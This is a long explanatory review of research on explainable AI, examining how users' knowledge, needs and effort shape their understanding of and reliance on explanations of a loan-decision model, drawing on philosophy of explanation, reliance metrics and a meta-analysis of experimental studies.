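# How a user's knowledge, involvement and effort affect whether an AI explanation is understood and trusted

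## What does it mean to understand an AI explanation and to trust it appropriately?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. It is needed because a machine learning model finds its own patterns in data, and nobody can read the reasons for a single decision directly from the thousands or millions of numbers that make up the model. People in banks, hospitals and courts still have to decide whether to follow the advice of such models. An explanation is any information that accompanies a model's output, or describes the model, and is meant to show why the model produced that output.

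Whether an explanation serves that purpose depends partly on the method and partly on the reader. A loan officer, a statistician and a refused applicant may learn different things from the same chart, or may not read it at all. Studying this requires defining "understanding" and "trust", because each word covers several things that do not always occur together, and experimenters do not all measure them the same way.

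### Four kinds of explanation for one loan decision

Lending is a common test case. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, gave participants loan applications with eleven features, including the loan amount, the applicant's income and whether the applicant had a credit history. Participants labelled each applicant "credit worthy" or "not credit worthy" with the help of a model's prediction. Suppose such a model rejects an applicant who has a steady income, wants to borrow $20,000 and has no credit history.

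A *feature attribution* gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Here it might show that the missing credit history counted strongly towards rejection, the loan amount counted slightly towards rejection, and the income counted towards approval. SHAP, a common method, divides the gap between this applicant's prediction and the model's average prediction among the features, using a formula from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players.

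A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would change the prediction. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for $14,000. The applicant can act on this explanation, but it doesn't show how much the applicant's income affected the decision.

An *example-based explanation* shows other cases, such as past applicants with similar profiles and what happened to their loans. The reader has to work out what the cases have in common. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) treats example-based and feature-based explanations as separate styles and also considers them in combination.

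*Written reasons* are explanations in sentences. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes feature attributions that someone has put into words from rationales that a language model generates about its own output. Either could read "the application failed mainly because there is no credit history". But unlike the attribution, which is based on a calculation, the rationale is further text from the same model and is not guaranteed to describe the process that led to the rejection.

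These kinds of explanation suit different questions. He and colleagues match SHAP to the question "why?" and counterfactuals to "why not?" and "what would it take to get the other answer?". They also include a what-if tool, which lets the user edit the profile and see the new prediction. All of these are *local* explanations, which concern one decision. A *global* explanation describes the whole model, for example with a curve showing how predictions change with income across all applicants.

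Most of these methods explain a model after its training. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that such methods replace a complex model with a simpler description, rarely capture it in full, and can disagree with one another. So a person may understand an explanation perfectly well and still misunderstand the model.

### Understanding, and the feeling of understanding

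*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into *comprehension*, or knowing that something is so, and *enabledness*, or knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. In the loan case, an applicant with shallow comprehension might know that credit history mattered most. Deep comprehension would include knowing how credit history and income work together in the model, and why. An applicant who can name one change that would secure approval has shallow enabledness. An officer who can tell from an unfamiliar file whether the model is likely to get it wrong has deep enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues do not treat deeper understanding as always better, since many people need only a single fact or action, and a long explanation would annoy them.

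The more important distinction for experiments is between *objective understanding*, what a person can correctly infer or predict about the model, and *perceived understanding*, how well the person says they understand it. An explanation can increase perceived understanding without increasing objective understanding.

The usual objective test of understanding is *forward simulation*, in which the user sees a new case, with or without an explanation, and predicts what the model will decide. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's decision, even when the model is wrong about the loan. Baer and colleagues ran a version of this test with curves instead of loan files. A highlighted region on each curve showed which part had determined the classification, and participants had to predict whether the AI would label the curve "Class A" or "Class B", so guessing would be right about half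 the time. They had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it. The AI was simulated and followed a known rule, so the experimenters knew exactly what a correct explanation looked like.

The term *counterfactual simulation* covers two slightly different tasks that involve changing a case. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), the user changes a feature to get a different prediction. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the input changes first, and the task is to predict the model's response. The first task is closer to what a refused applicant needs.

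Neither test captures everything. A person might predict well from a hunch they cannot put into words, so Baer et al. also asked participants to describe the rule and graded the descriptions. He et al. instead asked users which three features had most influenced their own decision, then compared the list with SHAP's ranking. This seems a weaker test, because someone who would have looked at income and credit history anyway can score well without having learned anything about the model.

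Perceived understanding is easier to measure because experimenters can ask participants to rate statements about the explanation on a numbered scale. Baer and colleagues took their statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which is widely used but, they note, has not been psychometrically validated.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

The standard account of trust in machines comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does. Beliefs about the system shape the person's trust, trust shapes their intention to rely on the system, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow.

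Trust and reliance do not always occur together. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option available. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Measuring reliance therefore requires a record of what people did, not just a questionnaire about trust.

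Too much reliance and too little both do harm. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. In studies of AI advice, *overreliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *underreliance* means rejecting correct advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) use *appropriate reliance* to mean accepting correct advice and overriding incorrect advice.

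Lee and See consider trust appropriate when it matches what the system can do, which they call *calibration*. People overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its ability, and distrust it when their trust falls short. A second property, *resolution*, is how precisely trust tracks differences in the system's ability. Suppose a lending model is right three times in four, and a loan officer believes that. The officer's trust is well calibrated, but it doesn't help the officer decide whether to follow the model's advice on a particular application. With better resolution, the officer would know, say, that the model does well on salaried applicants and badly on self-employed ones, and would weigh its advice accordingly.

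Researchers measure trust with questionnaires. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." Researchers measure reliance from users' behaviour. The *agreement fraction* is how often the user's final decision matches the AI's advice, and the *switch fraction* is how often a user who first disagreed with the advice then adopts it. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was good.

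### Two rates, and 100 loan files

To find out whether people follow the right advice, Schemmer and colleagues have the user answer each case alone, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. Without the first answer, an experimenter cannot tell a user who recognised good advice from one who would have said the same thing anyway. The procedure yields two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
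- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user stood firm.

Both measures range from 0 to 1. They exclude cases where the user and the AI agreed from the start, because the final answer in those cases cannot show whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

In this example, a bank has 100 past loan files and knows the right answer for each. The officer alone gets 55 right and the model alone gets 75. The table shows how those results overlap and how many final answers are correct under two pairs of rates, assuming the officer always keeps an answer that the model agrees with.

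| Before the advice | Files | Correct at rates 0.8 and 0.4 | Correct at rates 0.9 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 74 |

In the first case, the officer switches to the AI's answer in 24 of the 30 files where switching helps, a relative AI reliance of 0.8, and keeps their own answer in 4 of the 10 where keeping it helps, a relative self-reliance of 0.4. When the bank adds an explanation, these rates become 0.9 and 0.2. The score rises from 73 to 74, which a study that reported only accuracy would record as a small improvement. But the officer now gives up a correct answer for a wrong one in 8 files, up from 6.

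The explanation has not made the officer any better at telling good advice from bad. Before seeing it, the officer rejected the model's advice on ten files, wrongly in six and rightly in four. Switching to the model's answer on a random half of those files would, on average, correct three errors and introduce two, which is exactly the change in the table. Schoeffer and colleagues make the general point that an intervention can raise accuracy merely by getting people to follow the AI more often.

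Judged case by case, both officers rely on the model appropriately some of the time. Schemmer and colleagues also propose a test for the whole set, under which reliance is appropriate only if the user and AI together score higher than either does alone. Both officers fail this test, scoring 73 and 74 against the model's 75. With relative AI reliance at 0.9, the officer would have to keep their own answer in at least 4 of the 10 files to pass, for a score of 76. The highest score anyone could reach by choosing between their own answer and the model's is 85, and only if the model's errors have some pattern that a person could detect. If the errors were random, the officer's best policy would be to follow the model every time and accept 75.

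Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two failings and can lead to contradictions. The second officer made 8 of 11 avoidable errors by following the model, yet the officer's score of 74, above the human's 55 but below the model's 75, suggests someone who should have followed it more. Guo and colleagues therefore separate how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree from how well the person chooses when to follow it. The first officer follows the model in 30 of 40 disagreements. If the files held enough information to tell every case apart, 30 would be the right number, and this officer's whole loss would come from choosing the wrong files. Guo and colleagues also measure losses in payoffs, because a bad loan and a missed customer may cost the bank very different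 amounts.

Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it objectively. Ten used the older approach, which uses only the advice and the final decision, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two asked whether the technology's influence had helped or harmed the decision. Two papers that report "overreliance" may therefore be reporting different quantities. For example, the older approach counts the 15 files where the first officer's initial judgement and the model were both wrong, so the first officer overrelies in 21 of the 25 files where the model errs. Schemmer and colleagues would exclude those 15 files and count 6 of 10.

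Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and that in many real jobs the advice is already on the screen when the person starts thinking.

### What the user brings

Studies often sort users into experts and novices, or by job. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that both methods hide important differences. The role "consumer of the model", for example, covers both doctors and patients, who know very different things about medicine. A single scale from novice to expert leaves out what people have learned from experience rather than study. Sorting by job also tends to involve assumptions about what people need, so developers get detailed debugging tools while auditors, who might want the same detail, do not.

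Their scheme asks what kind of knowledge a person has and what it is about. *Formal* knowledge comes from books and courses, *instrumental* knowledge from using tools, and *personal* knowledge from living and working in a particular place. Each can concern machine learning, the *data domain* (the field the decisions belong to), or the *milieu*, which is the physical and social setting. For lending, the nine combinations might look like this:

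| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training a model | Practice with modelling software | Tricks picked up from building models |
| Data domain | Credit theory and lending law | Years of using credit-scoring tools | Memories of particular borrowers, or of being refused |
| Milieu | The history of redlining, the denial of loans to whole neighbourhoods | Familiarity with everyday AI such as virtual assistants | Values and attitudes from one's own community |

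The top row corresponds to *AI knowledge* in experiments, and the middle row to *subject knowledge*. A person can have plenty of one and none of the other. The bottom row gets less attention, but Suresh and colleagues argue for it using the example of lending. They consider an explanation of model components or of skews in the training data incomplete if it leaves out how policies such as redlining produced those skews.

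They treat needs separately from knowledge. An applicant may want to contest the decision, an officer to justify it to a customer, and a regulator to check that it complies with the law. Different people can share a need. The applicant's lawyer also wants to contest the decision, and both the lawyer and the officer have to judge how reliable this particular prediction is.

People with the same knowledge and needs can still differ in how much effort they put into an explanation. Effort depends partly on a personality trait that psychologists call *need for cognition*, which is how much someone enjoys and seeks out demanding thought. Two officers with the same training can differ widely in it. Effort also depends on circumstances. An officer with a queue of files has only a minute for a SHAP chart that the refused applicant might study all evening.

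## Why should the worth of an explanation depend on who receives it?

Suppose the refused applicant learns more from a SHAP chart than the hurried loan officer does. We could say that the chart is a good explanation which only the applicant used well, or that it is a better explanation for the applicant than for the officer. Philosophers of science argued about which view is right long before there were explanation tools for machine learning. Engineers can check an explanation against the model alone if it is good or bad in itself, but they also have to test it on people if its worth depends on the reader.

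### Theories with no place for the audience

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (Kim, 2018) contrasts two theories of explanation using the example of a kindergartner who asks a biomedical researcher why his older brother has Down's syndrome. The researcher hands him the latest paper on chromosome 21. On a *non-pragmatic* theory, an explanation is the correct answer to a why-question, so the boy has received one but not understood it. On a *pragmatic* theory, an explanation is a good answer for a particular audience, so the researcher has explained badly.

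The best-known non-pragmatic theories of explanation, Carl Hempel's and Wesley Salmon's, do not require a listener. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Hempel's theory deals only with the logical form of an explanation, while Salmon's requires real processes that connect the cause to the event. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, quote a later defender of this outlook, Michael Strevens, who compares the study of how scientists communicate explanations to an astronomer's study of atmospheric distortion, which is worth doing only to see the stars more clearly.

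This view is partly right. How a lending model processed an application is a fact about the model and doesn't depend on who asks. A pragmatic theory of explanation has to accept that fact while also accounting for the audience.

### One sentence, several questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and argues that the wording of such a question does not settle what it asks. The context has to supply three things:

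- The *topic* is the fact to be explained, such as the model's rejection of an application.
- The *contrast class* is the set of alternatives that the questioner has in mind. An applicant may wonder why the model rejected the application rather than approving it, or why it rejected this application and not a neighbour's. "No credit history" is no answer to the second question if the neighbour has none either.
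- The *relevance relation* is the kind of reason wanted. An applicant may want the features that lowered the score, a regulator the legal justification, and a developer the training data that taught the model to penalise a missing history.

Van Fraassen illustrates the last point with a story about a tower whose shadow spoils a terrace at teatime. The owner explains the long shadow by the height of the tower, which he built 175 feet high to mark the years since Marie Antoinette's birth. A housemaid says he built it that high so that its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love to a woman he later killed. In her version, the shadow explains the tower. A causal theorist can reply that the owner's wish for a shadow, not the shadow itself, was the cause. But the story still shows that what counts as an answer depends on what the questioner wants to know.

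Van Fraassen judges an answer against the background knowledge accepted in the context, not by whether people like it. A good answer is probably true, favours the fact being explained over the alternatives, and stays relevant once a better answer is known. At one university, women had a lower admission rate than men, so "Janet is a woman" seemed to explain why Janet was refused a place. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women applied more often to the departments that rejected most people. Once we know that Janet applied to one of those departments, her sex no longer helps to explain the refusal.

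The first of two serious objections is that the audience may not matter after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that some context-dependence disappears when the speaker states the missing part of the question. "Why did the model reject this application rather than approve it for $14,000?" has the same correct answers for everyone. So the contrast class shows only that people ask different questions, not that one answer to one question can be better for some people than for others.

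The other objection, from Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon, is that van Fraassen faces a dilemma. If he puts no limits on the relevance relation, almost anything can explain almost anything. If he does limit it, he has to accept that theories have an objective explanatory merit beyond fitting the observations, which he denies. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) treats the choice of relevance relation as a design task, in which the user specifies what sort of reason would count and the engineer builds a tool that supplies it. A chemist might ask for the part of a molecule that led a network to classify it as it did. This could work for chemists, doctors and forensic scientists, who have a rough idea of what they would accept, but a refused loan applicant may have no such idea.

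### Explaining as an act

Peter Achinstein's 1983 theory involves the listener more directly, because it defines the act of explaining before it defines the explanation it produces. As *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) presents the theory, a person explains something by saying words intended to make a question understandable. The speaker intends the listener to come away knowing that those words correctly answer the question.

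A correct answer can therefore fail by teaching the listener nothing. How much the speaker has to say also depends on the listener. To an underwriter, "thin file" may fully explain a rejection, while the applicant needs to hear that lenders have too little record of past borrowing to judge the risk. Both versions answer the same question with the same contrast, so this case is not open to the objection that the audience stops mattering once the question is stated in full.

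Achinstein's theory is hard to apply to software because it relies on the explainer's intention, and a SHAP chart has none. Sovrano and Vitali find his definition too abstract to program, so they replace the intention with a mechanism that answers questions the user has not asked, such as what something is for or how it works. Their version still takes the audience into account, and dropping the intention seems reasonable for a chart that nobody designed for this particular reader.

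### Páez and the subway map

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Páez argued that the field should stop looking for traditional explanations and aim for understanding instead. Traditional explanations have to be true, and Páez holds that nobody can give a true causal explanation of a single decision by an opaque model such as a deep neural network. Understanding doesn't require strict truth. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false.

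Páez's premise needs qualifying. Anyone with full access to a trained network can read every number in it and repeat the calculation, so in one sense a true causal account of each decision already exists. But nobody can follow that account. This supports the pragmatic case, because it shows that an account can be complete and correct yet useless to a doctor.

Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "felicitous falsehoods" for representations that help people understand because they depart from the facts. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel routes, but has to show the right lines, stations and interchanges. In AI, a small decision tree that imitates a large network can also help people understand, because they can read the tree.

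Páez says the simpler model should be as faithful to the original as possible, and its designers should be open about where it fails, because a user who doesn't know its limits may be misled. The model also has to suit the user's background knowledge and the time they have. Páez notes that none of the methods in a large 2018 survey came with real experiments on how long people take to understand the result.

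He also rejects a purely *functional* understanding, which means knowing only which inputs go with which outputs. Someone who changes a few inputs and watches the result learns a rule of thumb based on little evidence. The rule may fail on new kinds of cases, and it cannot show whether the model learned a lasting pattern or one that held only in past data. Páez wants at least a partial grasp of how the model works, which is much more than most explanation tools are designed to provide.

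### Understanding as a set of abilities

If understanding is the goal, it needs a definition and a way to detect it. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) set four criteria for a useful definition. It should draw on research across disciplines, cover different people's needs, allow measurement in experiments, and show how understanding contributes to goals such as fairness. They argue that defining understanding in terms of abilities meets all four. Definitions based on mental representations make understanding hard to measure, because experimenters can only observe behaviour.

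Their running example is a system that ranks job applicants, one of whom is called April.

| Ability | Example from the hiring case |
|---|---|
| Recognising what an output refers to | The hiring manager sees that the system ranks April tenth |
| Assessing whether it is adequate | April judges whether a protected attribute, such as her sex, led to her rejection |
| Predicting what the system will do | A job consultant expects the system to rank April highly |
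| Intervening to reach a goal | April adds influential information to her application, or a developer corrects an unfair system |
| Explaining causes or workings | The manager tells April why the system ranked her low |
| Designing a system that meets set requirements | A developer specifies the parts of a fair system and how they work together |

The later abilities tend to be harder, but the order is not strict. A programmer might be able to explain exactly how the system reached a ranking but not know enough about the job to judge whether the ranking was sensible.

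The same explanation can therefore be worth more to one person than to another, because they need different abilities. To find out whether the system treated her fairly, April has to assess one decision. An external auditor has to assess the system's statistics and also predict that it will keep behaving the same way. A feature attribution for April's application might give her what she needs but be of almost no use to the auditor. Experiments already test most of these abilities (forward simulation, for instance, tests prediction), though Speith and colleagues know of no study that tests designing.

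### Counting the bits

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, express the audience's contribution as a formula. They treat an explanation as something that reduces a user's surprise at a prediction. The value of explanation *e* for prediction *y*, to a user with background *u*, is

I(e; y | u) = H(y | u) − H(y | u, e)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Its unit is the bit when the logarithms are base 2, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the prediction that remains given the user's background. The second is the uncertainty that remains given both the background and the explanation. The difference is the *conditional mutual information* between explanation and prediction, given the user's background.

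Suppose a lending model approves applicants who have a credit history and rejects everyone else, and half of all applicants have one. Two officers know this rule. The first has not read the applicant's file, so she considers approval and rejection equally likely, and her uncertainty is −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit. The message "this applicant has no credit history" reduces it to 0, so the message is worth 1 bit to her. The second officer has read the file and already knows what the model will do. His uncertainty is 0 both before and after the message, so it is worth 0 bits to him.

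Jung and Nardelli represent the user's background with a summary of the case in the user's own terms, such as the guess that a simpler model would make. Their algorithm then picks a small set of features that best accounts for what the summary leaves unexplained. In their example, the task is to predict one pixel's brightness from the surrounding pixels in an aerial photograph of Helsinki. The average brightness of the surrounding pixels stands in for what an experienced user would expect. No people took part, so the example shows how to calculate a personalised explanation but not whether anyone would benefit from it.

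The formula also doesn't account for whether the user can decode the message. Suppose the first officer's screen shows "f7 = 0" instead of the sentence about credit history. If f7 is 0 when the history is missing and 1 otherwise, the statistical link to the prediction is unchanged, so the formula still gives 1 bit, even if the officer has no idea what f7 means. Any one-to-one code gets the same value as plain English, however long it takes the user to work out. Jung and Nardelli deal with comprehensibility only by restricting which explanations the algorithm may choose from, for example by capping the number of features.

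That restriction on what counts as an explanation also matters because, without it, the message "the model rejected this application" would get the highest possible score. The message removes all uncertainty about the prediction but gives no reason for it. The formula measures how much a user learns from a message about what the model predicted, so something else has to ensure that the message explains why.

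### What the listener has to decide

Harding and colleagues assume that "because" statements cite causes, and they judge an explanation by how it affects the listener's choices. The listener starts with beliefs about how the world might work and has a decision to make. The *goodness* of an explanation is the listener's expected payoff after hearing it minus their expected payoff without it. If the difference is negative, the speaker should not have given the explanation.

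In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks Alice why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch causes such fires, drought causes them, either is enough, or it takes both. In fact it takes both, so Alice could truthfully cite the thatch or the drought. Each answer rules out one of the four possibilities, so each gives Bob the same amount of information, about 0.4 bits. But Bob is deciding whether to replace his roof. Replacing it has a payoff of 0. Keeping it has a payoff of 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does. The expected payoff of keeping the roof is −1 if Alice cites the thatch, but −⅓ if she cites the drought, so the drought answer gives Bob less reason to make the right choice, which is to replace it.

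The thatch answer's advantage depends on Bob being a little unreliable. If he always chose the option with the higher expected payoff, he would replace the roof after either answer, or with no answer, because he already expects to lose ½ by keeping it. The thatch answer is better because people tend to choose correctly more often as the difference between their options grows.

The same approach offers a reply to those who think van Fraassen's relevance relation could be anything. After a fatal road accident, a doctor might cite haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, and a carriage-builder a faulty brake. Van Fraassen took such cases as evidence that the explanatory relation itself changes with the context. Harding and colleagues reply that all three cite parts of one causal story, and that which part is worth mentioning depends on the listener's decision. If the doctor had seen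 the crash and a court asked whether the driver was distracted, describing the internal injuries would not help the court, even though a doctor would normally cite them.

In this account, the speaker also weighs the listener's effort when choosing a message. "The short circuit caused the fire" and "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" may refer to the same event, but most listeners need more effort to work out the second. Someone who knows about the famous event but has never heard the term "short circuit" would need more effort for the first. The bit count doesn't capture this decoding problem, though Harding and colleagues don't say how to measure the effort for a real person.

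They assume in their examples that the speaker knows the facts and wants to help, so listeners can draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. If Bob asks Alice why a friend is cross and she says "because you were late", he can infer that the friend doesn't mind about the forgotten birthday, or Alice would have mentioned it. Someone who reads a chart showing three features may likewise conclude that nothing else mattered, when the designer only shortened the list to save space. The account also covers only a single question and answer, whereas explanation between people is often a joint activity in which each reply shapes the next.

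### The soothing falsehood

If an explanation is good whenever it satisfies its audience, a bank could tell every refused applicant that a careful system had weighed their case fairly, and count those who felt relieved as successes. Kim similarly asks why we shouldn't give oncologists a "hypnotizing explanation" if the aim is just to get more of them to trust an AI's diagnoses.

The measures above prevent some of this. A reassuring sentence that accompanies every decision carries 0 bits about any of them, however much people like it. Harding and colleagues score an explanation by the listener's actual payoff, so a comforting story that leads to a bad choice counts as harmful. But their formula for goodness does not itself require the message to be true, so a lie that produced the right choice would score well. Their examples also assume a cooperative speaker, but a bank that fears a lawsuit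 may not be cooperative.

The simplest remedy is to require explanations to be true. Gaszczyk notes in *Helping others to understand* that Achinstein's theory already does this, but objects that the requirement is too strong. Experts who explain a subject to a child, then a teenager, then a colleague use simplifications they know are false, and the child still seems to learn something. Kim's example is a picture of humans descending from apes, which may help a kindergartner more than an accurate account of a shared ancestor. A strict truth requirement would also rule out most methods that explain an AI model after its training, because they only approximate the model.

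Kim therefore asks only that an explanation be "reasonably accurate", which leaves open how accurate is enough. The subway map suggests that the acceptable amount of error depends on what the person needs to work out. Its false distances do no harm to a passenger choosing a line, but they can badly mislead a tourist deciding whether to walk, even one who likes the map. An explanation's worth can depend on who receives it without being decided by their opinion of it, and the objection gets most of its force from confusing the two.

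Kim's *grasp-ability test* builds on that difference. An explanation is good to the extent that its audience can answer relevant "what if things had been different?" questions, its content is reasonably accurate, and the right answers don't come from luck. In Kim's invented mortgage case, a Black applicant suspects discrimination. The bank submits ten equally qualified test applications, and the AI accepts all five from white applicants but only two of the five from Black applicants. The bank finds that the AI has linked African American names to poor postcodes, and poor postcodes to repayment. If the applicant understands this explanation, they can say that a whiter-sounding name would have made approval more likely. In this case, a good explanation gives the applicant grounds to complain instead of reassuring them.

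The test works because the correct answers come from the model, which an examiner can run again after changing the name on the application. A user's satisfaction with the explanation doesn't affect their score. Asking several questions also limits the effect of luck, since someone guessing between two options is right half the time but gets five in a row right only about 3% of the time. Good questions are hard to write, though. Kim's other example asks what would follow if a bird that the AI had classified as a cardinal had black wings, like a scarlet tanager. Kim marks "less likely to be a cardinal" as correct, but another option, "more likely to be a scarlet tanager", seems equally right.

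Speith and colleagues face similar worries about abilities. A person might parrot an explanation without grasping it, or predict a system's output by luck. They reply that neither counts as really explaining or predicting, and that experimenters can tell the difference by asking people to rephrase the explanation and to predict a range of altered cases. They also rule out self-reports, because these capture only perceived understanding. This is convincing advice for running an experiment, but it helps people outside one less. Nobody tests an applicant who reads a rejection letter at home, and Speith and colleagues acknowledge that where interests conflict, the party providing an explanation may have reason to create false confidence.

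Páez's doubts about functional understanding apply to both proposals. A person could pass a what-if test by learning which inputs go with which outputs, and then fail to predict the model's output for a new kind of applicant. More varied questions reduce this risk but can't remove it, because no test covers every case. The choice of questions matters even more when the examiner has something to hide. A bank that set its own test could ask applicants how income and loan size affect the decision, and record high scores without ever asking whether a different name would have changed it.

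## How much do explanations help users on average?

It helps to know the average effect of explanations before comparing users, because if explanations helped almost everyone a great deal, it would hardly matter who the user was. Researchers estimate this effect with a *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles published between 2020 and 2024. Participants chose between fixed options with a known right answer, for example whether a borrower would repay, whether a hotel review was fake or whether a mushroom was edible. The paper compared the share of correct decisions between groups. It left out studies that asked people to predict the model's output, so its results cover decision quality but not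 objective understanding.

### Half a standard deviation, and a tenth of one

The tasks differed in difficulty, so Haag converted each result to a *standardised mean difference*. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. For example, if loan officers judge 100 files each and get 70 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of them score between 60 and 80. If a tool raises the average to 75, the standardised mean difference is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5.

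| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval | Extra files right in the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 |
| AI with explanations against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 | 0.7 |

The first row mostly measures the value of the AI's advice, because the comparison group had no advice. The second row shows that adding explanations to the advice had a tiny effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen officer with advice and explanations would outscore a randomly chosen unaided officer about 64% of the time, but would outscore an officer with advice alone only about 52.5% of the time.

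*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found similar figures, with a difference of 0.59 over no help and 0.07 over AI advice alone, the second not statistically significant. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because eight of its nine articles are also among Haag's 27. Schemmer and colleagues also counted a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, whereas Haag allowed it as part of AI advice alone.

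An effect this small is very hard to detect in a single experiment. Researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09. Haag's whole comparison with AI advice alone had 7,706 participants. We should therefore expect chance to account for some of the disagreement between individual studies.

### Weaker studies report larger benefits

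*Risk of bias* is the risk that the way researchers designed, ran or reported a study pushed its result in one direction. Haag rated it with a standard checklist for randomised trials, and placed 17 studies at low risk, 12 at "some concerns" and four at high risk. In many articles, the researchers didn't explain how they had assigned people to groups, or check that the groups were alike at the start. Some also excluded participants after assigning them, which can matter a lot in studies of explanations. If people who lose patience with a long explanation are left out of the analysis, the explanation group keeps its more diligent members, and its average rises even if nobody learned anything from the explanation.

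Compared with AI advice alone, explanations had an effect of 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.28 in the high-risk studies. The differences between the three were larger than chance would easily produce (p = 0.02). There are reasons to be cautious about this pattern, though. The high-risk group has only four studies, and for the middle group Haag reports a confidence interval that includes zero and a p-value of 0.02, which can't both be right. He was also more lenient than the checklist, since he still rated a study as low risk if its only fault was that the researchers had not published a plan in advance.

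Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The estimate has moved by only 0.02, though, and the two intervals are nearly the same. With or without those studies, the data are consistent with a benefit between nothing and about one and a half files in 100. Haag found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

### How much do the studies disagree?

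The results of two studies of the same tool will differ a little by chance because the studies recruit different people. *Heterogeneity* is variation beyond what chance would produce. The usual statistic, I², estimates its share of the total variation in results. I² was 86% in Haag's comparison with no help and 50% in his comparison with AI advice alone.

A *prediction interval* gives the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably fall. I² doesn't show how far apart the true effects are, because it is a proportion. For explanations compared with AI advice alone, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval from −0.59 to 0.74. In the loan example, officers given a new explanation could judge about six fewer files correctly, or about seven more. The range is itself uncertain because it is based on only 11 comparisons.

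Haag's studies found that explanations can help or harm users. Visitors to a public art festival were better at judging mushrooms when an app highlighted the parts of the photograph that had influenced the AI. But in an investment game, explanations of the AI's predictions about borrowers sometimes led people to follow wrong predictions, and they did worse than people who saw only the predictions.

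Haag found no evidence that the kind of explanation accounts for such differences. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions differed significantly from zero, but when the three kinds are compared with one another, differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The intervals for example-based explanations and counterfactuals are wide, so this doesn't show that all three kinds are equally good. Haag suspects, but didn't test, that what matters is whether the explanation suits the task. A counterfactual might help someone explore how a system behaves but get in the way of a quick classification.

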